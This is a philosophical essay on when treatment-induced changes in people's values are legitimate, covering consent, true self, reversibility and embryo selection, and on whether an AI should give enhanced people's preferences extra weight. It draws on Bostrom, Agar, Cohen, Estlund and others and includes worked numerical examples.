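Patients often describe treatment as making them more or less themselves. Essentialists about the true self take this almost literally and think each person has a deep nature to discover. Existentialists think people create themselves by choosing what to endorse. The philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that the existentialist answer gives little guidance. A woman who doubts whether a desire is really hers may also doubt her reflections about it, so telling her to keep whatever she endorses on reflection doesn't help.

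Pugh and colleagues combine the two views. They define the true self as the values and rational beliefs that fit together and have developed over time through changes the person could understand. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and this moves him because he already dislikes the idea of dying that way. He gives up one value by appealing to another. Pugh and colleagues compare this to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

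They worry much less about changes to traits than about changes to values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's became hypersexual after brain stimulation. He could not control the urges, but he still disliked them, so he could weigh them against the relief of his symptoms and decide whether to continue the stimulation. A patient who becomes apathetic may be in a worse position, because he may stop caring about the things he would need to weigh.

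The account can protect values that most people would want a treatment to remove. Pugh and colleagues accept that someone who has had anorexia for many years may have built a coherent character around staying thin, and that her wish to stay thin may then be authentic. Other patients seem to have two coherent selves, one attached to the illness and one opposed to it. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill propose that in such cases doctors should favour the self whose values other people widely regard as reasonable. Pugh and colleagues reply that doctors would then be judging a person's individuality by the values of others, and could disguise paternalism as respect for her autonomy.

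There is little evidence about how often stimulation causes such conflicts. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 texts on the ethics of these treatments. Sixty-five were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten reported interviews, and only two were original studies with quantitative data.

### A route through the person's own reasoning

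Pugh and colleagues also compare Prozac with talking therapy. Prozac may improve a depressed woman's mood without changing her belief that she is worthless, and she may then feel that the good mood isn't hers. A therapist discusses the belief with her, so if her mood improves, she is more likely to understand why.

*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, makes a different case for gradual change. Its example is a racist who comes to care equally about everyone, either through years of experience and reflection or by taking a pill. The first route seems better, but effort alone cannot explain why, since making a task harder for no reason adds nothing to its value. The post argues that the slow route preserves more of the person, because many more thoughts and intentions connect his earlier and later selves. The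 pill comes closer to replacing him with someone else. However, this argument applies to any abrupt change, including one that follows a sudden insight, and it would be weaker against a pill that worked over ten years while he thought about the change.

A drug can also help someone reason without determining her conclusions. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues discuss psychedelics taken as part of moral learning, virtual reality that lets people experience someone else's situation, and an AI that questions its users as Socrates did. They argue that people can still take credit for becoming better if the technology only assists them, and that the objection that enhancement devalues moral achievement applies mainly to imaginary pills that guarantee improvement.

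Conversation can bypass reasoning too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tracked people's ratings of immorality and punishment at three points, in conditions intended to make them stricter, more lenient or neither, and found that the changes lasted. The researchers suggest that people might not be aware of such influence. A user who could not say what had changed her mind would be in much the same position as someone whose values had been changed by a drug.

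The invented drinker shows that a direct route can be legitimate. Semaglutide gave her no reasons to want less wine, though she did reason about whether to take it, and it would be absurd to insist that she argue herself out of her craving. A better version of the test may be whether her attitudes still respond to reasons afterwards, however she acquired them. David Wasserman and Matthew Liao suggested something like this for emotions in 2008. On their account, an authentic emotion usually fades when the facts no longer support it, is in proportion to its object and leaves room for other feelings. A woman with drug-induced sympathy would fail this test if a stranger's paper cut upset her as much as a friend's death, or if she kept pitying a beggar after learning that he was an actor.

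### Reversibility

A change in values seems safer if people can undo it, and the chance to change course is half of Ammann's account. It also limits the harm if we misjudge someone's consent or true self. If the ambitious woman's treatment wore off after a month, she could compare both lives and choose between them.

But a legitimate change may be permanent. Elster observed that preferences that come from learning tend to stay when circumstances change back, while the fox would want the grapes again as soon as it could reach them. Someone who has come to understand why slavery is wrong cannot easily return to her old view, and nobody should want her to. An illegitimate change can also be easy to reverse in principle. Elsa could leave the cult, and a treated woman could stop taking a pill, but neither wants to.

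An assistant therefore has to consider whether someone is likely to want to reverse a change, as well as whether they can. People who take a drug every morning decide whether to continue while it is still affecting them, whereas a drug that wears off makes them decide again without its influence. For the ambitious woman, a monthly injection that she could renew only after a drug-free week would be far safer than a daily tablet with the same effect.

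### When a treatment changes the judge

Most of these tests ultimately rely on the person's own judgement. She gives consent, approves of the result, works out which of her values fit together and decides whether to go back. A treatment that changes how she judges can therefore lead her to judge it favourably.

Pugh and colleagues use the apathetic patient to illustrate the problem. He may tell his doctor that he wants to continue stimulation because he doesn't mind its effects, but not minding is one of those effects. They would give his answer much less weight, especially if he had said something different with the device switched off. The best remedy, where possible, is to compare his answers with the device on and off. This comparison is impossible when the change comes from genes or a permanent treatment, and it is less useful for treatments that improve thinking. If a woman on a drug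 reaches a conclusion that she cannot follow once the drug wears off, her later objection may show only that she can no longer understand the conclusion.

An enhancement can also improve one part of a person's thinking while making another part worse without her noticing. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, cites evidence that modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improves attention and learning in healthy people but may make them less creative. Someone who concentrates better but thinks of fewer alternatives might become more confident in her values without realizing what she has overlooked. Carter argues that enhancement as such does not threaten a person's intellectual autonomy, as long as it is integrated well enough with her own thinking that she still directs it.

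A treatment that biases people towards approval makes their approval weak evidence, but it makes their regret strong evidence. Suppose that 99 per cent of people approve afterwards if a treatment was good by the standard they held before it. Because the treatment also makes them easier to please, 90 per cent approve even if it was bad by that standard. An assistant that starts with even odds should raise its estimate that the treatment was good only to about 52 per cent if the user approves:

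0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

If she regrets it, the chance that it was bad is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a treatment that made people needlessly gloomy would have the opposite bias. But if the direction of the bias is known, an assistant can give more weight to answers that go against it.

### Children chosen as embryos

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought an embryo's inability to consent was a serious objection to designing children. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he argued that a girl who learned that her parents had chosen her genes for a purpose might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. Parents also try to shape their children through upbringing, but an adolescent can question and reject her upbringing in a way she cannot with her genes. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because we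 can reasonably presume that almost anyone would consent to that.

The usual reply is that no child consents to unselected genes either. A girl who is persistent by luck had no more say in it than one whose parents selected for persistence. Habermas could answer that only the second girl's persistence reflects her parents' plans for her. This changes how she relates to her parents, but it doesn't make her values any less her own. The difference also shrinks once selection is widely available, because an unselected child could then ask why her parents had left her character to chance.

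Selecting an embryo affects which person is born but doesn't change anyone's values, because a child would not exist if her parents had chosen another embryo. Editing alters an embryo that might have grown up with different inclinations, so it comes closer to changing a particular person without her consent.

The size of the effect matters too. By the earlier estimates for personality traits, selection would make a child only slightly more persistent on average, and she could never tell how much of her persistence came from her parents' choice. What they said about it might affect her more. If they kept telling her they had picked her because she would never give up, she might find it very hard to quit the violin.

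For such children, whether the trait leaves them free to form their own aims is a more useful test than consent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents should not close off choices their children could make as adults. Selecting for persistence does fairly well by this standard because persistence helps people pursue almost any aim, including aims their parents oppose. Selecting for obedience would do badly. But a very persistent person may stay too long in the wrong marriage or career.

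### The tests applied to three cases

The first case is the hypothetical drinker, who takes semaglutide because she wants to drink less. The second is a woman who asks for a treatment that would permanently increase her empathy, though no current drug can do this. The third is a child whose parents selected her as an embryo for persistence.

| Test | Drug for craving | Lasting increase in empathy | Embryo selection for persistence |
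|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Passes | Passes in part: she agrees, but cannot know what it will be like | Cannot apply |
| Approval afterwards | Probably passes | Probably passes, but the treatment may have produced the approval | Probably passes, but a less persistent child might be just as content |
| True self | Passes: she already wanted to drink less | Passes if she already valued kindness | Cannot apply: she had no earlier values |
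| Own reasoning | The decision passes, the drug's effect does not | Passes if she still draws her own conclusions | Fails, though she can reflect on the trait later |
| Reversibility | Probably passes, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts | Fails | Fails for the genes, though she can change her habits |

The tests give the most consistent results for the craving drug. Only the reasoning test counts against it, and even there the drinker made the decision herself. The results would also be mostly consistent for a worker whose employer secretly drugged him to make him content. The change would fail the tests of consent, true self and reasoning, and he could hardly reverse a change he didn't know about, but he might well approve of it afterwards. The approval test can give a different result because it is the only one a treatment can pass simply by being effective.

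Whether the woman's empathy treatment is legitimate depends on details she could partly control. She could first try a temporary version to learn something about what the permanent one would be like. She should make the final decision after the trial dose has worn off, because while it lasts she might think it callous to go back. If she had never cared much about kindness and wanted the treatment only to please her church, the change would be harder to defend, even though her consent would be just as clear.

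Three of the tests are of little or no use for the embryo, because she could not consent, she had no earlier self, and her later approval is weak evidence. An AI that met her as an adult should therefore treat her persistence as it would anyone else's. Any complaint about legitimacy concerns her parents' decision, and ignoring her values would punish her for their choice.

### What an assistant could check

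*Constructive Alignment* shows how designers might turn some of this into rules. Besides later approval, it would limit how far an AI can shift someone's preferences. The designers first choose a baseline, such as how she would develop if the AI did little or if she had a human tutor. If Δ is the distance between her expected preferences under the AI's plan and under the baseline, the AI must keep Δ below one limit at every step and keep the sum of all the Δs below another:

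Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≤ B

Another rule forbids the AI from making her more mistaken about facts that affect her preferences, but it does not cover moral disagreements. When the AI is unsure what she really wants, it should keep her options open.

These limits would stop the ambitious woman's assistant from steering her to the clinic, where she would change a great deal at once. They might also stop the drinker's assistant from booking the appointment she asked for, because a distance measures how much she would change, not whether she wants to. The designers could solve this by using a good doctor as the baseline. Such a doctor would refer the drinker but not press the ambitious woman, and the assistant could then do the same. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for someone whose existing course is harmful, as in addiction.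 It leaves the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to settle.

An assistant could apply the tests less formally by holding the changes it initiates to a stricter standard than the changes its user requests. If a user has said she doesn't want her values altered, the assistant should not recommend a treatment that would alter them. If she later asks for the treatment herself, it could ask her again on different days and in different words, find out her reasons, explain what she might stop caring about, and keep a record of her answers for them both to consult later. If she still wanted to go ahead, refusing to help could obstruct a legitimate change. A permanent treatment, or one that affected her judgement, would call for more time and a reversible trial if one existed.

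The wife who wants to stop missing her friends could pass all these checks, and an assistant that only compared her answers would then book her appointment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning assistants with standards for a good assistant that the people affected negotiate, rather than with one person's preferences. Such standards could require an assistant to tell her about other ways out of her situation before helping her adapt to it, as a good doctor or social worker would.

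Sometimes an assistant will discover an illegitimate change only after it has happened. Suppose the ambitious woman's employer had pressed her into treatment and she returned to her assistant contented. The assistant would be wrong to serve her old ambition against her will, because she has to live with the results. It could help with what she wants from day to day, tell her what she used to say about ambition and who had wanted her to change, and look for a way to reverse the treatment in case she asked for one.

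## Should enhanced people's preferences count as a better standard than ordinary people's?

If someone's values change legitimately, people acting on her behalf have reason to follow her new values. That doesn't mean an AI should use those values to decide for everyone else. Enhanced people might sometimes be better judges of what is good, and their judgements would then be useful evidence, as a good doctor's are. But better judgement is a poor reason to give their wishes more weight than other people's, and ordinary people would struggle to confirm that enhanced people's judgement was better.

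Imagine a town of 1,000 adults that uses an AI to plan how to spend a yearly surplus. A hundred of them have chosen a treatment that permanently increased their empathy. They now want to send half of the surplus to famine relief abroad, while the other 900 want to send a tenth and keep the rest in the town. Everyone knows the same facts about the famine. The treatment may have helped people notice something their neighbours miss, or it may only have changed what they feel.

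### Better judges of what is good

The case for treating enhanced people's preferences as a better standard rests on the philosopher David Lewis's definition of value, which Bostrom (2003) adopts in *Transhumanist Values*. Under this definition, your values are the things you would wish to want if you knew fully what they were like and were thinking as clearly as you could. Nobody meets these conditions, but enhancement might bring some people closer to them. Someone who feels more of what a hungry stranger feels may be better acquainted with famine, and someone who reasons better may think more clearly about it. If so, an enhanced person's preferences are better evidence of what her neighbours value than their own preferences are.

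Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines posthumans as beings with a capacity for health, thought or emotion far beyond what people can now reach without new technology. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or ambitions, and Bostrom suspects that people are just as unable to understand what posthumans would care about. Yet on Lewis's definition, some of those things could be values for people today, because people would want them if they understood them.

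Ordinary preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want. In a survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent of respondents said they wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Later, 64 per cent said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. At least 37 per cent therefore seem to have given conflicting answers.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu describe more systematic defects. They argue that people evolved to care about small groups and the near future, and that their concern barely grows with the number of victims. These limits mattered less when nobody could do much damage. Now a few people with the right weapon could kill millions, and whole societies can change the climate. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity urgently needs to become more altruistic and fair, by biomedical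 means if safe ones exist. Enhancing people is different from putting enhanced people in charge, but their argument supports the idea that enhanced people could judge better. Nearly everyone already accepts that ten deaths are worse than one, so a treatment that made people feel the difference would help them judge by a standard they already hold.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects that dogs have a much better sense of smell than people, and nobody thinks that people should therefore adopt dogs' values. In a letter replying to him, printed in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), Bostrom agrees that people have no general reason to defer to posthumans, who might be brilliant and morally corrupt, or might lack some sensitivity that good judgement requires. He claims only that people who examine their values carefully will find some that they could fully realise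 only with posthuman capacities. Good health is his clearest example. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari thinks that only a benefit of this kind could morally justify becoming posthuman, but he finds Bostrom's argument for it badly deficient.

Bostrom's reply makes the argument more plausible, but it also requires anyone who wants to follow the treated people to show what they are better acquainted with. The treatment might make hunger vivid to them but not other considerations, such as the pleasure their neighbours take in the town's theatre. They would then understand only one side of the choice better. Lewis's definition also ties a value to the person who holds it, so what a treated woman wants is good evidence about what her neighbour values only if the two were alike before the treatment. The people who volunteered for more empathy probably already cared more about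 strangers than their neighbours did.

### Human values for human beings

Agar thinks that enhanced people could be entirely right about what is good for them and still have no authority over anyone else. His view, which he calls species relativism, is that some experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. He adds that radical enhancement would probably produce beings who are no longer human. If both claims are true, ordinary people have no more reason to adopt such beings' preferences than a dog's.

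Agar's favourite illustration is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with emotionless "pod people". As Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar holds that the pod people are satisfied with their lives and glad to be rid of their emotions, and that there is nothing objectively bad about being one. But he thinks it would still be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards.

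Agar worries most about relationships. He and his co-author McDonald take the title of *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) from the biblical figure who loses ten children and later has ten more. Few parents would think that the second ten made up for the first. They argue that too much enhancement threatens people's relationships with others, which gives almost everyone a compelling reason to refuse it. Bostrom's description of the early stages of becoming posthuman includes a similar loss. His imagined person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends who discuss things that now seem more important. Bostrom says that this person's life has improved by any reasonable criteria. She would probably agree, but her old friends might not, and she might not have agreed before she changed.

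In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) disputes both of Agar's premises. He argues that people everywhere value survival, their children and some security, but disagree so much about everything else that a list of human values would be short. The list might also include a dislike of human limits, since people in many societies resent ageing and weakness. Agar defines a species by who can breed with whom, and Blackford doubts that enhancement would create much of a barrier to breeding. People who never aged might mostly marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species.

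Davies suggests a better version of the argument that doesn't mention species. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. That is a human way of life, but she still has a reason to resist it because her present values matter so much to her. On this version, the ambitious woman can refuse to be judged by her contented self even though the treatment would leave her fully human.

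The revised argument also protects the treated townspeople. Their concern for strangers is now one of the values that matter most to them, so the AI cannot dismiss it as alien. Agar would have little reason to dismiss it either, because he accepts enhancement within or close to the present human range, and some people are already as empathetic as the treated townspeople. He rejects only changes that go far beyond that range, such as an intellect that dramatically exceeds Einstein's. Choosing the best of ten embryos for intelligence, which might add about 5 IQ points, would also be well within his limits.

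### Keeping what already has value

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people should have some bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, which gives them a reason to keep human nature as it is even if the alternative would be better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen would keep *David*, because its value belongs to that particular statue and a more beautiful one could not replace it. People also value some things because of their own history with them, as a bride values her wedding dress long after she could afford a better one.

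Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. He considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all of people's bad features, because those features help make human beings the particular creatures people cherish, and because those creatures are us. A designer who agreed with him might keep an AI aimed at ordinary human values even after admitting that enhanced people's values were better.

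Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu reply that this reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to. Cohen allowed other values to outweigh his bias, and thought justice always does. Human survival might outweigh it too, if Persson and Savulescu are right about the danger. Some enhancements also preserve things people cherish. For example, a man called Charles loves his wife, but his pathological envy is wrecking their marriage and therapy hasn't helped. If he takes a drug that reduces his envy, he gives up a feature of himself to keep a marriage he values far more.

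Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also distinguish changes that preserve a thing's character from changes that damage it. All Souls College in Oxford remained the same college after it installed electricity, but a glass tower in the main quadrangle would damage its character even if it were built gradually. They call changes of the first kind "organic", by which they roughly mean that the new form continues the thing's history, though they admit that the idea is hard to pin down. More empathy might be an organic change for someone who had always tried to be kind, but might damage the character of someone who had not. They agree with Cohen that even a justified change may involve a loss worth regretting.

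Cohen's argument is about whether to change people, so it gives no basis for ranking them once they have changed. After the treatment, the hundred townspeople are existing human beings with a history, and the same bias now favours leaving them as they are. The town could use the argument when deciding whether to offer the treatment, but an AI that met treated and untreated people together would need another reason to prefer either group.

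### Knowing better and having a say

Even if the treated people do judge better, the AI may have no right to give them more weight. Philosophers have long debated whether wiser people should have more political power. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and in 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. David Estlund objected in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule. A dietitian, for example, knows better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she has no right to decide his meals. Estlund argued that power over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the wise are.

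Estlund's argument fits well with the idea that everyone above a certain level of ability has equal standing. John Rawls compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some lie closer to the centre. A woman with an IQ of 140 has no more rights than one with an IQ of 100, and she would not gain any from a drug that raised her IQ to 200. People on opposite sides of the enhancement debate agree about this. In the letters of 2007, James Hughes, a defender of enhancement, calls for solidarity among equal citizens whatever their biology, and quotes Agar's view that posthumans would have moral status too. Bostrom also assumes that human and posthuman persons would have equal moral status.

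Jason Brennan made the best-known case against equal votes in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right not to have incompetent voters decide how they live, just as a defendant has a right not to have an ignorant or irrational jury decide his case. The aims of a powerful AI could affect people far more than any jury's verdict. In the town's case, the people with the most at stake are starving abroad and have no vote, so they would suffer from any mistake the untreated majority made.

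Brennan's example supports a minimum standard of competence better than it supports extra weight for the most competent. Courts keep incompetent people off juries, but they don't give more competent jurors extra votes. The starving people's interests are a strong reason for the AI to help them, but it can consider those interests directly. If it gave extra votes to the townspeople who pity them most, its help would depend on how many people happened to take the treatment. Someone would also have to decide who counts as competent. Estlund warned that any group chosen for its education may share other features, perhaps unnoticed, that do more harm than the education does good.

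A minimum standard of ability could become dangerous for ordinary people if most of the population were enhanced. The philosopher Daniel Wikler pointed out in 2009 that how much ability a person needs depends partly on how complicated a society makes its institutions. Enhanced people might write contracts, tax rules and ballot papers that others could not follow, and then appoint guardians for them, as courts now do for some people with severe intellectual disabilities. Equal standing can protect ordinary people only if it does not depend on how their abilities compare with everyone else's.

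### Successors who need no permission

Some people would say it doesn't matter whether today's population approves of enhanced people's values. Many of the people from 1800 in Yudkowsky's example would have rejected modern values, but later generations didn't need their permission to adopt them. Every generation has replaced the last one's values with its own. If enhanced people are simply the next generation, an AI should serve whatever they turn out to want.

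Ted Chu goes further in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which Blackford discusses at length. Chu thinks that humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" that are intelligent, non-biological and always evolving. He thinks peace and human happiness matter only as far as they serve this purpose. Blackford asks why anyone would be obliged to pursue it. The obligation does not come from law, from existing moral systems or from what most people want, and Chu doesn't believe in a personal God who could command it. By Chu's own account, the result would not include us and would be far beyond our understanding. Blackford concludes that people have no reason to adopt such a goal unless it somehow serves values they already have.

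The more modest argument about generations is harder to dismiss, but it confuses whether successors need permission to act on their values with whether earlier generations have reason to care what those values are. A grown woman doesn't need her mother's permission to vote as she likes, but her mother could still have had reason to care what kind of person she became. If successors' values needed no approval of any kind, parents could select an embryo for cruelty and do nothing wrong, as long as the child grew up to enjoy being cruel.

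A defender of the argument can reply that enhanced people will be real people, and that an AI that ignored their values would subject them to the wishes of the dead. This is a good reply once they exist, and it means the AI should then count the treated townspeople and their children as fully as anyone else. But it gives nobody a reason to create successors whose values they find horrifying, and it doesn't cancel what people owe to those already alive. Bostrom imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing everyone alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He thinks this would be plainly wrong, however good the replacements' lives were, because human beings are not disposable.

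### How could ordinary people tell?

An AI could count everyone's wishes equally and still consult the treated people as witnesses. Their testimony would be more useful if the treatment had improved their judgement than if it had only changed it. The untreated majority cannot tell which happened just from how often the treated people disagree with them. Suppose that ordinary people answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly. Someone whose treatment corrected every mistake would disagree with them about 10 questions, and so would someone whose treatment reversed 10 of their answers at random. The first person would be right about all 100 questions, but the second would be right about only 82 on average, because an average of nine of the ten reversed answers would have been correct before.

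Ordinary people could distinguish them only if they already knew the right answers, so they could test only the parts of moral judgement for which answers exist. For instance, researchers could ask treated and untreated people to predict what refugees say they most need, then ask the refugees. If the treated people predicted better, their empathy would be helping them understand other people accurately. However, a good confidence trickster can also read people well, and knowing what someone needs doesn't determine how much of the town's money should go to meeting those needs.

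Treated people could also explain their reasons. If they pointed out that the town had forgotten a consequence of spending so little on relief, their neighbours could check the claim, and it would no longer matter that the people making it had been treated. But explanations protect listeners less when the speaker is much better at arguing than they are. They also fail when an enhanced person's reasons are too complicated for anyone else to follow, which is when her help would be most useful. Agreement among people with different starting values and kinds of enhancement would be more convincing, but there is little evidence so far that better reasoners converge.

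John Harris, who strongly supports cognitive enhancement, doubts that strengthening people's moral feelings would improve their judgement. In a 2011 paper, he argued that moral judgement means working out what would be best all things considered, and that no feeling can replace this reasoning. The same dispositions that lead people to do wrong are often necessary for doing right. For example, someone who could not bear to hurt anyone might fail to stop a murderer. Harris also thought that good behaviour is a virtue only if people are free to do wrong, and he worried that moral enhancement would take away that freedom. He preferred education and better reasoning.

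Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by nature are not less free than others. They could do wrong but see good reason not to, and a treatment might give other people the same motives. This convincingly answers Harris's worry about freedom, at least for treatments that leave people able to choose, but it doesn't answer his worry about judgement. Feeling more for the victim doesn't make a judge better at deciding who committed the crime, and the treated townspeople are not necessarily better at dividing a budget.

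The people who design a moral enhancement may build their own faults into it. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. If he had been able to make a drug for moral improvement, he might well have made one that increased obedience. The people who took it would have agreed with him, and he could have presented their agreement as proof that the drug worked. Designers today presumably have faults that are just as hard for them to see.

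Persson and Savulescu accept that morally imperfect people would have to develop and use any moral enhancement, but the same is true of moral education. Parents and teachers have always passed on their own prejudices, and some moral progress has happened anyway. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because children can rebel against their teachers, and pupils of different teachers can compare what they learned. An enhancement would be similarly open to correction only if it left people able to criticise it and no single group designed everyone's enhancements. Robert Sparrow warned in 2014 that even a bogus science of moral enhancement could give some people an excuse to claim political power. An AI that gave extra weight to enhanced people's preferences would give people a strong incentive to make such claims.

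### The reversal test and a drug for empathy

The untreated majority may be biased too, and think their present level of empathy is right merely because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey that offered Californian electricity customers the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, about 60 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those who had the much less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

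Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to expose this bias in debates about enhancement. Someone who thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, has to explain why the present level is about the best one. If she can't, she probably has status quo bias. The Alignment Forum's entry *reversal test* quotes the reasoning behind this. A trait such as lifespan or intelligence could have a wide range of values, and very few of them can be better than all the values near them, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one of those few.

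If the AI asked the 900 about a drug that lowered everyone's empathy, nearly all of them would say it would make the town worse. If they also reject a drug that would raise empathy, they need a reason to think the present level is right. Evolution alone doesn't give them one, because human empathy evolved in conditions very different from those in which people now decide how to respond to famines abroad.

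There are better reasons to object to the drug than a general feeling that it would be unnatural, and researchers could investigate them. Nurses who share too much of their patients' distress may burn out. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that empathy favours people who resemble us and single victims with a name and a face. If so, more empathy might make the town spend a fortune on one well-publicised child and neglect thousands of others.

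Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, in which the trait would change by itself. Suppose a pollutant in the water is about to lower everyone's empathy, so the town gives everyone a drug that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later, the pollution and its effects disappear, but the drug's effect remains, and empathy starts to rise above the old level. The town could give everyone a second drug to bring it back down. People who would let empathy rise cannot really believe that the old level was best. Choosing the second drug would at least show that they object to more than change itself.

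The test cannot settle whether the treated people have better values. To apply it, people must judge whether a change would have good consequences, and they need some standard to do that. The 900 might judge a more empathetic town by how it neglects its own streets, while the 100 might judge the same town by the lives it saves. Both groups could apply the test without bias and still disagree.

Good consequences would not show that the treated people judge better, either. More empathy might improve the town by making people more patient with each other, even if it made their views on famine relief worse. In that case, the town should offer the drug, but the AI should still be careful about taking their advice on relief.

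The test also has little force against someone who agrees with Cohen. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a large bar of chocolate, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. But the students may have grown fond of their gifts, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this need not be irrational. Similarly, a man might refuse to give up his envy because it is part of the human nature he cherishes. He has made no mistake about consequences, and may admit that a world without envy would be better while still not wanting it.

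Empathy also has several parts that can change separately. A drug might increase people's distress at someone else's pain without increasing their wish to help, or make them care more about their friends but no more about strangers. The town could conclude that it needs more of one part and less of another. If it decided that some increase would be good, it could not use the test to determine how much.

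### When only some people are enhanced

Even if the AI counts everyone equally, its target will change as more people take the treatment. How it changes depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. The simplest methods are averaging the shares people want to spend on famine relief and letting the majority decide. In the table, "extra weight" means an average in which each treated person counts nine times.

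| Treated adults out of 1,000 | Equal average | Majority vote | Average with extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 10% | 30% |
| 400 | 26% | 10% | 44% |
| 600 | 34% | 50% | 47% |

If everyone's preferences are averaged equally, each new treatment moves the budget slightly. Under a majority vote, the first 500 treatments have no effect, but the 501st gives treated people a majority and raises relief from 10 to 50 per cent. If treated people get nine votes each, a tenth of the town has as much influence as everyone else combined.

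An AI could also give enhanced people extra weight without anyone having decided that it should. In the usual model of value learning, β measures how reliably someone picks the option she prefers. When there are two options and she values one of them d more than the other, the chance that she picks it is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

Suppose that in another town some people take a drug that improves their reasoning and raises their β from 1 to 4. They prefer plan B, everyone else prefers plan A, and both groups care equally strongly, with d equal to 1. Ordinary people will pick the plan they prefer about 73 per cent of the time, and enhanced people about 98 per cent. If an AI pooled all their choices as if they came from one typical person, it would conclude that the town favoured B once about a third of the population was enhanced, because the other two-thirds would more often choose the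 plan they didn't prefer. The designers could prevent this by estimating each person's preference separately before combining the estimates.

Enhancement might also change the relative sizes of the two groups. Suppose that the number of births stays constant and one child in three has an enhancement that doubles her lifespan from 80 to 160 years. Once the population stabilizes, half of the people alive will be enhanced. In his letter in the Hastings Center Report, Bostrom estimates that life expectancy would rise to about 1,000 years if nobody died of disease. If enhanced people lived that long and others still lived to 80, the enhanced would eventually make up half of the population even if they were only about 7 per cent of births, though this would take centuries. Giving every living person's preferences equal weight would be fair at every moment but would gradually give control to whoever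 lived longest.

Counting only the wishes people had before enhancement would remove any incentive to enhance them to win votes. But, as with extrapolation, it overrides adults who freely chose to change, and people selected as embryos have no earlier wishes to count.

Many defenders of enhancement would deal with unequal influence by giving everyone access. Bostrom thinks that ideally everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and Hughes compares enhancement to literacy and laptops, where the usual answer to inequality is to give more people what the rich already have. Wide access would be fairer than letting a wealthy few buy both better minds and more influence. But the opportunity is valuable only to people who want it. Agar's readers might refuse radical enhancement even if it were free, and they would still have to live with everyone else's choices. If nearly everyone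 accepted, few unenhanced people would be left to compare with the enhanced.

The two groups could also want such different things that no average of their preferences would suit either. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that humanity might split in two, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Where an AI can serve the groups separately, for example by running different schools, it doesn't need to combine their wishes. It would still have to combine them on matters that affect both groups, such as climate and war.

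Counting everyone's preferences equally would then protect ordinary people only while enough enhanced people cared about them. Blackford warns of hostility and civil strife if humans and posthumans stopped feeling spontaneous empathy for each other. Hughes asks whether it would be acceptable for posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for mere humans, and thinks that concern for preserving solidarity should limit which enhancements people may choose. If most people were enhanced and didn't care about ordinary people, an AI that only added up preferences would do whatever that majority wanted. To protect the minority, its designers would have to give everyone some rights that majority preferences could not override, such as a right to refuse enhancement and to keep using institutions that an unenhanced person can understand.

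## Could a series of approved changes end in values that no one would have approved?

Rights can protect people who refuse enhancement, but they don't limit how far everyone else's values can move over several generations. Suppose parents have their children edited to feel less jealousy, because jealousy ruins marriages. The children grow up calmer about love and come to see long grief as pointless suffering, so they edit their own children to recover from a death within weeks. The grandchildren wonder why people need close attachments at all, and they edit out the need in the next generation. Each generation approves of its own change, but the first, which wanted to save marriages, would have been appalled by descendants who don't miss anyone.

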